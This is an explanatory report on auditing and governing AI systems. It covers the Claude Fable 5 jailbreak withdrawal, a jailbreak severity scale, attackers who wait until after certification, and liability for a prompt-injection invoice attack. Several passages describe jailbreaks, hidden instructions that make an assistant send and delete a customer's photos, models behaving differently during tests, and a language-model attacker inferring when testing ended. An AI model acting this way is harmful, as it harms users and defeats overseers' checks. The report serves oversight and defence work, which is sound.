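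Access to the internals includes the weights, the calculations inside the model, and versions with some safeguards switched off. With it, the auditor can use gradients to search for attacks and can test each safeguard separately. If a model without its filter answers every harmful question, the filter is the only thing preventing those answers, and the auditor knows to spend the remaining time on it. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), Casper, Ezell and colleagues argue that auditors need this kind of access and also documents about how the developer built and tested the model. Under the EU's Code of Practice, evaluators should get access to internals and less restricted versions, as appropriate. The Accord's published terms set no minimum level of access.

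Records can reveal flaws that no reasonable number of prompts would. The retailer's engineers tested 1,000 PDFs and never tried the older invoice format. An auditor who could only chat with the assistant would probably miss it too. An auditor with access to error logs and emails might notice that the assistant behaves strangely whenever that format arrives, or find an email in which an engineer suggested testing it and a manager said there was no time.

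Developers have understandable reasons for refusing such access. Weights are worth stealing, logs contain customers' conversations, and each additional person with access adds risk. An auditor can work on the company's premises or computers, which protects the secrets but lets the company see what the auditor tries. A dishonest company could then make its system recognize tests and behave differently during them, as Volkswagen did with its diesel cars. Even the best current audits can't rule this out, according to Brundage and colleagues' grading.

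The audit's scope also limits the auditor. If the company chooses the scope, it can exclude a channel because it is unimportant, expensive to test, or already known by the engineers to be weak. Readers of the final report can't tell which reason applied unless the auditor has to publish it. A better contract would let the auditor add channels without permission and spend part of the budget on them.

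Customers may not get the version that the auditor examined. Developers often give testers a model before it is finished, which leaves time for repairs but also for changes that nobody outside tests. An auditor can record a digital fingerprint of the model's weights and compare it with that of the released model. This comparison wouldn't catch a change to the filters or to the hidden instructions placed before each conversation, either of which can make a safe model unsafe. Replaying some of the tests from ordinary customer accounts after launch would catch more, at little expense.

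### Who pays the auditor: a trial in Gujarat

An auditor who finds too much may not get hired again. Few people dispute this, but it is hard to measure because we rarely know what an honest auditor would have reported. A trial in the Indian state of Gujarat provided that information.

Factories there with a high potential for pollution must have an outside auditor measure their emissions and report to the state regulator. The factory chooses the auditor and pays the bill. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan divided 473 factories at random into two groups and followed them for two years. In one group, the old system continued. In the other, of 233 factories, the researchers changed several things at once:

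- They assigned auditors to factories at random.
- They paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central fund.
- Engineers measured some of the same chimneys and pipes again soon afterwards, without warning the auditors which ones.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings matched the engineers'.

Under the old system, auditors reported that about 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particles in smoke. Engineers measured the true share at about 59%, so auditors had reported at least 52 of every 59 offending factories as compliant. Many of the false readings were just below the legal limit, where someone inventing a plausible number would place them.

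Under the new system, auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory complied. Auditors who worked in both groups at the same time were also more truthful in the reformed one, so hiring more honest people does not fully explain the difference. In response, the factories cut pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, with the largest cuts among the worst polluters.

The Gujarat study is unusually good evidence that auditors' reports depend on who picks and pays them. It can't show which change mattered most, because the researchers made the changes together. It also covers only small engineering firms in one Indian state, and a famous AI evaluator might have more reputation to lose. But concern for their reputation didn't stop the Gujarat auditors from misreporting, and under the Accord's December hires each company picks its own auditor, as firms in Gujarat did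 under the old arrangement.

The six companies could copy the Gujarat reform by paying into a common fund whose administrator assigns auditors by lot. CAISI is the obvious public body to run the fund, but an assessor that depends on politicians isn't necessarily better than one that depends on its client. According to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), staff at the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, a Commerce Department division that appears to be CAISI under a new name, were recently asked to report informally to a White House office. The lottery also works less well if only a few teams are good at the job. Most auditors in Gujarat could presumably use the instruments, but a randomly chosen AI auditor might never have broken a model's safeguards.

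A larger difference is that the auditors in Gujarat knew what to measure. The law specified the pollutants and their limits, and the smoke came from chimneys that were easy to find. Reports were false mainly because people wrote down the wrong number, so rewarding accuracy fixed much of the problem. An auditor looking for unknown attacks on an AI system can report honestly and still miss them.

The repeat measurements don't translate easily either. A very different second reading from the same chimney casts doubt on the first engineer's work. But when a second red team breaks a model that the first could not, the first may have been lazy, or the second may have had a lucky idea. Paying teams according to how well their results agree would be harmful, since the safest way to agree is for them all to run the same well-known attacks. Repeat checks are better suited to matters of fact, such as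 which version the team tested and whether a reported jailbreak works.

Paying auditors from a central fund removes their reason to hide the weaknesses they find, but they will find more only with more skill, time or access.

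## When a safeguard fails after approval

Before Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, testers from two governments and several private organisations spent thousands of hours attacking its safeguards. Three days after release, a government order led the company to withdraw the model from everyone. Nobody had found the kind of failure the testers reported as absent, so their main finding was still true. The dispute was about a smaller failure, and no one had agreed in advance how serious a failure had to be to justify withdrawal.

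### The withdrawal of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Both use the same underlying model, which can find and exploit software flaws better than almost any human expert. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a few trusted organisations for defensive work. Fable 5 was for the general public, so Anthropic added classifiers, smaller AI systems that watch each conversation and block dangerous requests. It set them to also block many requests that were probably harmless, so that an attacker who got slightly past the boundary would still be some way from anything dangerous.

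The US government, the UK's AI Security Institute, private organisations and Anthropic's staff had all tested these safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*. None of them found a universal jailbreak, but they found narrower ones. The UK institute developed a jailbreak for single messages within hours and extended it to longer agent tasks within days, according to the model's documentation, as summarised in *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026) from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. Anthropic had said at launch that somebody would probably find a universal jailbreak eventually.

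Researchers at Amazon then found a way past the safeguards. They got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. The government learned of their report, and on 12 June Anthropic received an export-control order barring all foreign nationals, wherever they were, from using either model. The order also covered Anthropic's foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. CNAS describes the order as the first use of export-control powers to restrict an AI model.

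Over the next two weeks, Anthropic trained a new classifier to recognise the behaviour in the report. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) puts the classifier's success rate against the reported technique at over 99%. On 26 June, the government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 became available again the next day.

### Two readings of Amazon's report

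Anthropic argued that a narrow jailbreak was no reason to recall a product used by hundreds of millions of people. It said that every safeguard in the industry has narrow jailbreaks, so the same standard would stop nearly all new releases. It also argued that this jailbreak gave attackers nothing new. When it tested less capable models, including its own Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, many found the same vulnerabilities. All eight models it asked to produce the demonstration code could do so, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5.

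The government's reasons are much less well documented. Its letter gave no details of the security concern, and Anthropic said it had by then received only verbal evidence. According to CNAS, the administration described the source as a "highly credible trusted partner" and issued the order when Anthropic did not immediately fix the jailbreak and disable access.

There is a reasonable argument for acting quickly. Only Fable 5's safeguards kept the public from using the abilities of Mythos 5, and nobody could be sure on 12 June how large the gap in those safeguards was. The UK institute had needed only days to turn a jailbreak for single messages into one for long tasks. The first public account was also incomplete. Anthropic's statement that evening mentioned only the discovery of minor, already known vulnerabilities, while its later post also mentioned the exploit code.

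But the order was an odd way to deal with this risk, since it would have let a malicious American keep using the model. The available evidence also mostly supports Anthropic's view of the finding. Anthropic made the comparison with weaker models itself, but Katie Moussouris, a security expert whom Anthropic did not pay to read the report, reached a similar conclusion. She says, in comments that Willison (2026) quotes, that the model's behaviour is ordinary defensive work and that no developer can remove it without making the model worse at fixing bugs. Anthropic also reports that the government's own researchers at CAISI consider both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong.

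None of this shows that the government should have waited. It might have been right to pause a model over a serious but unconfirmed report, even if the problem later turned out to be minor. Judging that requires knowing what officials had seen, and they haven't published it.

### What the repair cost

The new classifier flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, though Anthropic doesn't say by how much. When it blocks a request, it notifies the user and passes the request to Opus 4.8, so a programmer still gets an answer, but from a weaker model. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* describes triggering the safeguards while using Fable 5 to look for research papers on jailbreaks.

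The over-99% figure applies only to the technique in Amazon's report. If 1% of attempts still got through, someone who made 70 attempts would have about an even chance of at least one success, although Anthropic expects that the answers wouldn't be detailed enough to help an attacker. A bigger concern is that an adaptive attacker will change the technique, as Nasr and colleagues did to break defences that had stopped older attacks. The evidence for Fable 5 is better than it was for those defences, because Fable 5 also withstood FAR.AI's tests in July.

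Anthropic has since tried to reduce the burden on defenders by checking who they are. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes three tiers of less restricted access for vetted security professionals. The company's models for the general public still blocked most cyber work in October. This arrangement helps a security company with time to apply more than it helps a hobbyist who maintains a small but widely used piece of software. It also gives attackers a reason to steal a verified account.

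### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

In June 2026, Apostol Vassilev of NIST published a proof that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every possible prompt, according to Resilient Cyber. The proof doesn't show that the remaining gaps are easy to find, or that exploiting them would produce anything dangerous. A regulator therefore needs some way to tell a serious jailbreak from a trivial one.

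After the Fable 5 episode, Anthropic published a draft scale for this purpose, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It has five levels: CJS-0 (informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) and CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. An assessor scores the jailbreak on four criteria and adds up the points:

| Criterion | What raises the score | What scores zero or low |
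|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | The output speeds up even experts in hacking | Existing tools or weaker models can do the same |
| Breadth | The technique works for many targets and kinds of attack | It works on a single vulnerability |
| Ease of weaponisation | It works on the first or second try, with little skill | It needs skilled prompting and many retries |
| Discoverability | The technique is already public | It takes months of specialist work to find, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret |

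If the capability gain is zero, the scoring stops and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0. Otherwise, the total score sets a minimum level. Assessors may raise it, for example if the developer has no quick way to fix the problem, but they may not lower it.

Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. If a jailbroken model had found the flaw that month, when no other tool could, the jailbreak would score as severe because it would have given attackers something valuable that they couldn't get elsewhere. Finding the same flaw with a jailbroken model today rates only CJS-0, because every security scanner already detects it.

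By that logic, Amazon's finding would probably have scored CJS-0 or close to it, if the government had accepted Anthropic's comparison with weaker models. The two sides would at least have known which fact they disputed. A score also helps a developer decide which reports to address first, whereas a failed test only shows that something needs fixing. For the worst jailbreaks, Anthropic promises to start work on temporary protections as soon as it confirms their severity. It doesn't specify a level at which it would withdraw a model, which was the main question in June.

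### Disputes about the scale

Adding up the points can understate how serious a jailbreak is. A jailbreak that exposes one devastating flaw scores nothing for breadth, and nothing for discoverability if the finder keeps it secret. Anthropic lets assessors raise the level in such cases, but the result then depends on their judgement rather than the points.

The capability criterion also depends on what other companies sell. If a rival releases a model with weak safeguards, a jailbreak of Fable 5 that provides the same help becomes less serious on the scale. This is a sensible way to measure what the attacker gains, but a poor way to measure whether a developer has done its job, because every developer can point to the weakest model on the market.

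Resilient Cyber treats the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates software flaws from 0 to 10, as a warning. For years, American federal agencies set repair deadlines largely by these scores, even though the basic score doesn't reflect whether anyone is exploiting a flaw or whether an attacker can reach it. The article cites research in which choosing repairs by score alone worked no better than choosing them at random. The government has since replaced the scores with a method that accounts for more of the circumstances.

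The jailbreak scale has the same gap, because it leaves out what the model is connected to. The same jailbreak is more dangerous in an agent that controls a company's servers than in a chatbot that only produces text. The scale also covers only hacking. A trick that makes the retailer's assistant pay forbidden refunds doesn't help anyone hack, so it would score CJS-0 however much money the retailer lost. The retailer needs its own scale, probably one that measures losses in euros.

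CNAS proposes its own four criteria. Two of them, how widely a jailbreak works and how dangerous the results are, closely resemble Anthropic's. A third, how far the technique has spread, largely overlaps with discoverability. The fourth, depth, distinguishes jailbreaks that work in a single message from those that keep working through a long conversation or agent task. Depth seems worth adding, since an attacker who wants a whole cyberattack needs the jailbreak to keep working for many steps.

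People also disagree about who should own the scale. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken*, AI Frontiers supports a shared scale but objects to developers grading reports about their own models, because a successful jailbreak embarrasses them. Resilient Cyber would give the work to an independent body, preferably OWASP, a software security non-profit that is already building a broader scoring system for AI. Resilient Cyber's author is a founding member of that project. In November, the Frontier Model Forum, whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, proposed a rating system similar to CVSS (Ferreira, 2026, *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*). A scale run by the whole industry makes it harder for one company to grade itself leniently, but the companies still grade one another.

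### An attacker who waits for approval

Tests also miss later attacks, because every test ends before most attacks begin, and attack methods improve in the meantime. In January 2026, one of Anthropic's defences withstood 1,700 hours of red-teaming and 198,000 attempts without a universal jailbreak, according to CNAS. The following month, the UK institute announced its automated attack method, the strongest of its kind.

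Some attackers may also wait until the assistant has been approved. Suppose a supplier sends the retailer delivery notes, which the assistant reads. The supplier behaves honestly while the testing firm examines the assistant, then starts hiding instructions in the notes once the retailer has its certificate. Tests that end when the certificate is issued cannot detect this attack, because it has not started yet.

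Singh (2026), in *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries*, calculates how much damage such an attacker can do. Let $p$ be the failure rate without an attack and $v$ the higher rate when the attacker is active. Each use after approval then adds $v - p$ failures on average, and $H$ uses add $H(v-p)$. The attacker gets this opportunity only if the evaluator approves the system. But an inactive attacker leaves the system looking exactly like a sound one, so the chance of approval is the same as for a sound system. If the evaluator approves sound systems with probability at least $1-g$, the expected number of extra failures is at least

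$$H(v-p)(1-g)$$

With 40 uses, $v = 0.9$, $p = 0.225$ and $g = 0.05$, the formula gives $40 \times 0.675 \times 0.95$, or about 26 extra failures. The 0.225 failure rate comes from a simulation in which cooperating robots sometimes planned to move too close to each other, so it is much higher than a retailer would tolerate. If the supplier sends 1,000 delivery notes in a year, and if hidden instructions work one time in five and honest notes almost never cause a failure, the formula gives about 190 bad decisions.

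The number of tests doesn't appear in the formula. As long as sound systems still pass as often, an evaluator can run ten times as many tests, or demand a much stricter result, without reducing the damage that an attacker who waits can do. Stricter tests can also require a very large number of trials. In one of Singh's examples, it takes about 23,000 to rule out an increase of one percentage point in the failure rate.

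The result depends on several assumptions:

- While inactive, the attacker leaves no trace in anything the evaluator can observe.
- The attacker can tell when the evaluator has approved the system.
- The evaluator can't withdraw the approval, and nobody inspects the system afterwards.
- The attacker keeps access after approval, and the attack still works.

It also describes the worst case, showing what a capable attacker could achieve but not how likely such an attacker is. An ordinary fraudster who discovers the assistant a month after launch hasn't deliberately waited to attack, but the retailer has the same problem if nobody is checking.

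The second assumption is often true, because companies advertise their certificates, but it may not be necessary. In one experiment, Singh hid the moment of approval from a language model that controlled the attack, and gave it only unreliable hints. On average, the model put the chance that testing was over at 7% during the tests and 74% afterwards. With meaningless hints, its estimates were 14% and 49%. The useful hints also raised successful attacks per run of eight tasks from 1.41 to 2.07, but this result is less certain, because the difference could disappear if the runs with missing results had all gone the other way.

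In another experiment, Singh let 48 simulated banking assistants pass their assessment, then continued running each one both with and without an attack. All 48 had behaved well throughout the assessment. They broke a security rule in 96 of 192 tasks when attacked and in none of the 191 tasks they completed when not attacked. One task without an attack was left unfinished.

Each factor in the formula can be reduced. Expiry dates reduce $H$, the number of uses before someone looks again. A fixed limit on what the assistant can do, such as €50 per refund, reduces the loss from each failure. Rejecting more systems reduces the last factor, but it also turns away sound products. The remaining option is to keep inspecting systems after approval.

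### What continued inspection can achieve

Singh also designed a monitor that watches every use after approval. It keeps a running score that rises after each failure and falls after each success, and it shuts the system down permanently when the score passes a set level. The level depends on how often the operator is willing to shut down a sound system by mistake. If that chance is at most $a$, and the operator tolerates a failure rate of $p$, the number of failures above the tolerated rate can't exceed

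$$\sqrt{\frac{H}{2}\left(\ln\frac{H}{a} + \frac{1-p}{4p}\right)} + 1$$

This holds for at least eight uses, whatever the attacker does, even if the attacker can see the score. The important difference is that the limit grows roughly with the square root of $H$. With the same failure rates as before, and $a = 0.05$, the two formulas give:

| Uses after approval | Extra failures an attacker can expect with no inspection | Most extra failures possible with the monitor |
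|---|---|---|
| 40 | 26 | 13 |
| 100 | 64 | 22 |
| 10,000 | 6,413 | 257 |

Singh tried the monitor on 48 simulated deployments of 24 tasks each, against an attacker who knew exactly how it worked. The average number of security violations fell from 12.00 to 3.81. But the monitor shut down 45 of the 48 deployments, and the average number of tasks completed or attempted fell from 24 to 12.21, so part of the improvement came from doing less work. In 48 deployments without an attack, the monitor never triggered a shutdown, but by the $3/n$ rule this doesn't exclude a false-alarm rate of about 6%.

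The attacker can still exploit the tolerated failure rate. If the retailer accepts failures in 0.3% of conversations and the true rate is 0.1%, an attacker can add about 20 failures in 10,000 conversations that look like ordinary bad luck. The guarantee also doesn't undo harm done before the shutdown, which matters far more when a robot injures someone than when the retailer loses €50 on a refund.

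Monitoring also depends on identifying which uses failed. A conversation that ends in a fraudulent refund looks like one with a satisfied customer until somebody checks the order. Checking every conversation by hand would cost more than most assistants save, so the retailer would probably check a random sample. If its staff carefully review 5% of conversations, or 500 out of every 10,000, they will catch their first fraud after about 20 frauds on average, at a cost of roughly €1,000 in refunds. They have a 95% chance of catching at least one in the first 59 frauds.

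Inspection also reduces customers' privacy. Anthropic required customers of Fable 5 to let it keep their data for 30 days so that it could investigate jailbreaks, and it acknowledged that this had real downsides with customers. A hospital or law firm may be unable to accept such a condition. *Anthropic Details Response to Security Incidents, Unveils Enterprise Safeguards* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that by September the company was offering business customers a system that monitors automatically for misuse without retaining data. This is presumably enough to stop an attack that the monitor recognises. If the monitor misses an attack, investigators who learn of it later will have fewer records to work with.

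### Approval that a regulator can withdraw

Monitoring limits the damage only if somebody can act on an alarm. The Fable 5 order showed that a government can get a hosted model off the market within hours, and also how blunt that power is. A business that had built its customer service on Fable 5 would have lost access to the model on a Friday evening, through no fault of its own and with no date for getting it back. If it switched to another model, it could have learned little about the new assistant from its tests of the old one.

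CNAS lists several weaker responses, including fixing the particular jailbreak, changing the safeguards more generally, and limiting access to people with verified identities. Cutting off public access comes last on the list. For the retailer's assistant, a certifier could similarly suspend approval for one file type and leave the other channels open. A false alarm does less harm when only part of the approval is withdrawn, so a regulator can act on weaker evidence.

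CNAS also wants a permanent process for deciding among these responses. CAISI and the National Security Agency would receive reports, reproduce each jailbreak, try it on other companies' models and assess its severity. With this process in place in June, officials would have learned whether weaker models could do the same before they issued the order, rather than after. But reproducing an attack takes time, and an attacker may be using it in the meantime. Briefly suspending the affected function while officials check the report might be a fair compromise.

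Anthropic agrees that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but says this should happen under a law with a transparent process based on technical facts. It has promised to give officials earlier access to its most capable models, to tell them about significant jailbreaks, and to let them test new safeguards independently. These commitments would make another surprise less likely, but they are voluntary and still don't specify what finding would lead to a withdrawal.

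### Bug bounties

A certifier can also use a bug bounty, which pays outsiders to report flaws, to continue the search after the approved testers finish. Bounties suit the problem of unlisted channels because participants choose where to look. A Polish speaker or someone with an old invoice program may try something that no professional team considered.

After the withdrawal, Anthropic opened a programme for reporting cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5. According to AI Frontiers, anyone can report a jailbreak without signing a confidentiality agreement, publish it after coordinating the timing, and tell other affected companies. But the programme pays nothing. Anthropic and OpenAI do pay for jailbreaks that concern biological and similar weapons, but only researchers they accept can take part, and the confidentiality agreements can cover even flaws the company has already fixed. Google DeepMind,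 Meta and SpaceXAI exclude jailbreaks from their programmes.

In October 2025, one of the article's two authors sent SpaceXAI a universal jailbreak, with evidence that the model had given instructions for building a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply.

The article proposes an independent clearinghouse that would receive reports, grade them, alert every affected company and let the finder publish after a fixed period. A similar centre has coordinated reports of ordinary software flaws since 1988. The clearinghouse would also publish how many jailbreaks researchers find in each model and how long repairs take. Buyers would find these figures more useful than a two-year-old certificate. The drawbacks include the need for staff to sort through weak reports and the risk that a central collection of working jailbreaks leaks.

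Even with better rules, a bounty has to compete with what the finder could earn by using or selling the flaw. A €500 bounty will attract an honest customer who stumbles on the retailer's weak invoice format, but not a gang that expects to make €40,000 from it.

### Re-testing after updates

Repairs and updates change the product that the testers examined. When Anthropic strengthened Fable 5's classifier, more requests went to Opus 4.8, so the safety of the service depended more on a second model. In Franco's tests, a single persuasive message worked on Fable 5.1 far more often than it had on Fable 5.

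Retesting everything after each change would be too slow for a service that its maker updates every week. A sensible certifier would match the test to the change. It could replay saved attacks after every update, which takes little effort, and commission new red-teaming when the maker replaces the model, adds a tool or opens a new channel. The maker would have to report such changes, and it has some reason to understate them. A regulator can check by comparing the live service's answers with those of the approved version.

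If the certifier re-tests on the same date each year, from accounts that the attacker can recognise, the attacker can stop for that week and start again afterwards. Re-tests should therefore come at unannounced times and look like ordinary traffic. In the delivery notes example, this still wouldn't be enough, because testers who write their own notes will never see the supplier's. Somebody also has to examine the notes that the supplier sends.

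## Developer liability for a failure outside the tests

A customer of the retailer receives an emailed invoice for something she never ordered. She attaches it to a chat with the assistant and asks, in English, whether she has to pay. The retailer also prints photographs and lets the assistant manage the albums customers store there. A fraudster has hidden instructions in the invoice, and the assistant follows them. It sends the fraudster her 4,000 family pictures and deletes the originals. The fraudster then demands €300 to return them.

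Before launch, the assistant passed 1,000 tests, all of them short English chats without attachments. How much passing them helps the retailer in court depends on where the customer sues and what she lost.

### Losses the new EU rules cover

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), makes manufacturers pay for certain kinds of harm caused by their defective products, even if the manufacturers were not careless. It applies to products that reach the market from 9 December 2026. The EU's 1985 rules still cover an AI assistant launched before then, although a substantial later change can make it count as a new product.

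Only people can claim for their losses under the Directive, not companies, and only for death, injury, damaged property, and destroyed or corrupted data. Some variations on the invoice attack show where the limits lie:

| What the assistant does | Does the Directive cover the loss? |
|---|---|
| Deletes a customer's family photographs | Yes, though there may be little to pay if she can restore them free from a backup |
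| Deletes a photographer's business archive | No, because the photographer uses the data professionally |
| Reveals a customer's address and orders | Not by itself; she can claim under data protection law |
| Pays a customer's refund to the fraudster | No, because the loss is purely financial |
| Tells a customer to bypass a heater's safety switch, which starts a fire | Yes, for burns and damage to her home, but the retailer may argue that bad advice is information and not a product |

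The failures the retailer worried about most, leaked details and forbidden refunds, therefore mostly fall outside the Directive. Customers can still use data protection law, contract law or national rules on negligence, which the Directive leaves in place.

### Who counts as the manufacturer

Software is a product whether it runs on the customer's phone or in the cloud, according to the recitals in the European Union's *Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024). The retailer probably counts as the assistant's manufacturer, because it had the assistant built and put its own name on it.

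The company that developed the rented model can also be liable, as the manufacturer of a component, if the model was defective and made the assistant defective. The customer can then claim the whole amount from either company, and whichever pays can try to recover some of it from the other. The retailer can't take away her claim through its terms of use.

The developer doesn't have to pay if it proves that the defect came from the retailer's design or instructions. It would probably argue that any model can sometimes be tricked, as Dziemian and colleagues' contest suggests, and that the retailer shouldn't have let this one delete albums without asking the customer first. The argument would be weaker if the developer had advertised its model as safe for reading strangers' documents.

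### What makes the assistant defective

A product is defective if it lacks "the safety that a person is entitled to expect", or the safety that the law requires. Courts apply the expectations of the general public, not those of a particular customer. They consider all the circumstances, including how the maker presents the product, its reasonably foreseeable use, and any cybersecurity requirements that affect safety.

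Under the recitals, foreseeable use includes uses that result from "lawful and readily predictable human behaviour". The customer was the one using the assistant, and she did what the retailer had invited her to do. The retailer might argue that it didn't have to foresee this use because hiding instructions in an invoice is unlawful, but it was the fraudster who did that. The fraudster's conduct matters instead because a cybersecurity vulnerability can itself make a product defective.

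It is harder to decide how much resistance to attack the public can expect. No assistant resists every hidden instruction, and the Directive doesn't treat a product as defective merely because a better one exists. But a customer who asks about an invoice can reasonably expect to keep her photographs, and asking her for confirmation would have saved them. A warning not to attach files from strangers wouldn't by itself make an otherwise defective assistant safe.

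The 1,000 English chats are of little use to the retailer. They may show that it took some care, but liability under the Directive does not depend on care, and the chats provide no evidence about documents. They could even hurt the retailer's case if its website advertises the assistant as "independently tested for robustness", because a court might decide that the public could expect more from the assistant.

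### How the customer can prove her case

The customer must prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them, which is difficult without access to the assistant's internal workings. Once she has shown that her claim is plausible, she can ask the court to make the retailer disclose relevant evidence, possibly including the list of channels it decided not to test. The court must keep the disclosure proportionate and can protect trade secrets.

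The court then presumes that the assistant was defective in any of these situations:

- The retailer fails to disclose the relevant evidence.
- The assistant breaks a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent this kind of damage.
- An obvious malfunction causes the damage during foreseeable use.

A breach of mandatory requirements would be hard to show here. The assistant is not a high-risk system, so Article 15 of the AI Act doesn't apply. Even for the credit assistant, a customer would have to prove that the security was not "appropriate". A customer would have a better chance of showing an obvious malfunction. The recitals of the Product Liability Directive give the example of a glass bottle that explodes, and an assistant that erases an album when someone asks about a bill seems comparable.

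Another presumption applies if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. The customer then only has to show that a defect is likely, and she doesn't have to explain how the AI works. The recitals mention machine learning as a possible source of such difficulty. The retailer may rebut any of these presumptions, but it needs evidence about how the assistant handles documents, which a company that tested only English chats doesn't have.

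### Defects that nobody could have discovered

The retailer can escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect, given the state of scientific and technical knowledge. According to the recitals, the standard is the most advanced knowledge accessible to anyone, so it doesn't matter whether the retailer's engineers knew about the problem.

This defence probably fails for the invoice. Researchers have published attacks through documents for years, and a tester could have found the weakness by trying them. The defence concerns whether anyone could have discovered the defect, so it would probably not help the retailer to argue that nobody knew about this particular wording or file type. A weakness that lets one attack in five succeed is easy to discover. The defence is stronger for an undetectable backdoor, at least if the retailer didn't plant it.

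EU countries can restrict the defence, so the customer's chances could depend on where she lives. Countries may keep existing laws that exclude the defence, and may introduce new exclusions for specific kinds of product if these are proportionate and serve the public interest.

A manufacturer normally isn't liable for a defect that appears after launch, but this exception doesn't apply to software it still controls. A retailer that can update its assistant at any time still controls it. If a new attack appears six months after launch and the retailer fails to make an update needed to keep the assistant safe, it can't avoid liability by showing that the assistant was safe at launch.

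The Directive makes manufacturers pay for harm that results from a missing update, but it does not require them to provide updates. They can decide whether updating the product or paying for the harm is cheaper. Liability normally ends ten years after the product reaches the market, so a manufacturer that chooses updates may have to maintain a chatbot for that long.

### The fraudster's share of the blame

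Under Article 13, a third party's role in causing the damage doesn't reduce the retailer's liability. The recitals mention someone who exploits a cybersecurity vulnerability. The customer can therefore collect the full amount from the retailer even though a criminal wrote the invoice, leaving the retailer to pursue the criminal.

This protects her only if the assistant was defective. If a court decides that the attack was too sophisticated for the public to expect the assistant to resist it, the retailer owes nothing under the Directive. A court may also reduce her compensation if she was at fault, for example if she negligently ignored an update that would have prevented the damage. Opening an attachment to ask whether it is genuine hardly seems negligent.

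### When conformity helps a European defendant

A court considers safety requirements among other circumstances, so a retailer that met a relevant requirement has a better argument. The argument is strongest if the requirement addressed the same danger, for instance if the assistant had passed a demanding test with hostile documents.

Although a court can presume a defect when a product breaks a mandatory requirement, meeting the requirement creates no presumption that the product was safe. The AI Act's presumption of conformity doesn't change this, because it concerns compliance with the AI Act. Compliance is a full defence only if the law required the defective feature that caused the damage. No law required the retailer to leave documents untested or to let the assistant delete albums.

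### Negligence and design defects in American law

In the United States, the customer would usually sue under state law. To win a negligence claim, she must show that the retailer failed to take reasonable care and that this caused her loss. A federal judge, Learned Hand, expressed the idea as a formula in 1947. Skipping a precaution is negligent if its cost, $B$, is less than the probability of the harm, $P$, multiplied by its size, $L$:

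$$B < P \times L$$

Suppose testing documents and adding a confirmation step would have cost $20,000. If there was a 10% chance of an attack doing $500,000 of damage, the expected loss was $50,000, and the retailer should have spent the money. If the chance was one in 1,000, the expected loss was only $500, and skipping the precaution was reasonable. The probability used here, $P$, is the one a sensible company would have estimated before the attack. Courts rarely do this arithmetic, but it shows why foreseeability matters so much.

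She could also claim that the assistant had a design defect. American courts use two main tests for this: whether the product was as safe as an ordinary consumer would expect, and whether the design's risks outweighed its benefits, usually compared with a feasible safer alternative. The missing confirmation step would support her claim under both tests.

Both tests assume that the assistant is a product, which is far from settled. Courts have typically treated software as a service, according to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026), so they may not extend strict product liability to language models. In 2025, however, a federal court in Florida let product claims against the chatbot company Character.AI proceed. The ruling came at an early stage and covered defects in the app's design rather than the ideas its characters expressed, although Tech Justice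 Law Project, a campaign group, presents it as a decision that the company's language model is a product.

### Why compliance is usually only evidence

American courts generally let a jury consider that a company followed the regulations, but the jury can still find the company negligent or its product defective. Regulations usually set a minimum. They can go out of date, and their drafters may not have foreseen the danger that later caused the harm. Congress can make approval a stronger defence, as it has for some medical devices, but there is no comparable federal approval for chatbots.

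Compliance would be much stronger evidence in the retailer's favor if a regulator had considered hidden instructions, chosen a test for them, and known everything the retailer knew.

Showing that its competitors also test only English chats doesn't help the retailer much. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a federal appeals court held tug owners responsible for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive the weather warnings. Most tug companies didn't supply radios either, but the court decided that an entire industry can be careless.

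### When a stranger's crime breaks the chain

A defendant in an American court can argue that someone else's crime, not its own carelessness, was the legal cause of the harm. This argument sometimes works if the crime was unforeseeable, but it usually fails if the risk of that kind of crime was the reason the defendant should have taken more care. For example, a landlord who leaves a broken lock on the front door can't easily blame the burglar, because locks are meant to keep burglars out.

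The retailer is in much the same position as that landlord, because the reason to test an assistant with hostile documents is that criminals write them. The retailer would have a better argument if the fraudster had found the customer's address among her photographs and later attacked her at home, because a court might find the attack too remote from a failure to test invoices.

OpenAI has made a related argument in a lawsuit alleging that ChatGPT encouraged the gunman in a mass shooting at Florida State University. OpenAI says it could not have known his plans and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. The alleged criminal in that case was a user who harmed other people, whereas the fraudster attacked the assistant itself, so a court could accept OpenAI's argument and still hold the retailer responsible.

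### Whether published attacks make a channel foreseeable

The customer would describe the danger broadly, as instructions hidden in a document, and the retailer as narrowly as possible, perhaps as new wording in an obsolete type of invoice file. American courts usually require a defendant to foresee the general kind of harm but not exactly how it will happen, which favours the customer.

Published research also helps her, because it shows that attacks through documents are well known. The ban on some image generators in Article 5(1a) of the AI Act also depends partly on what was foreseeable.

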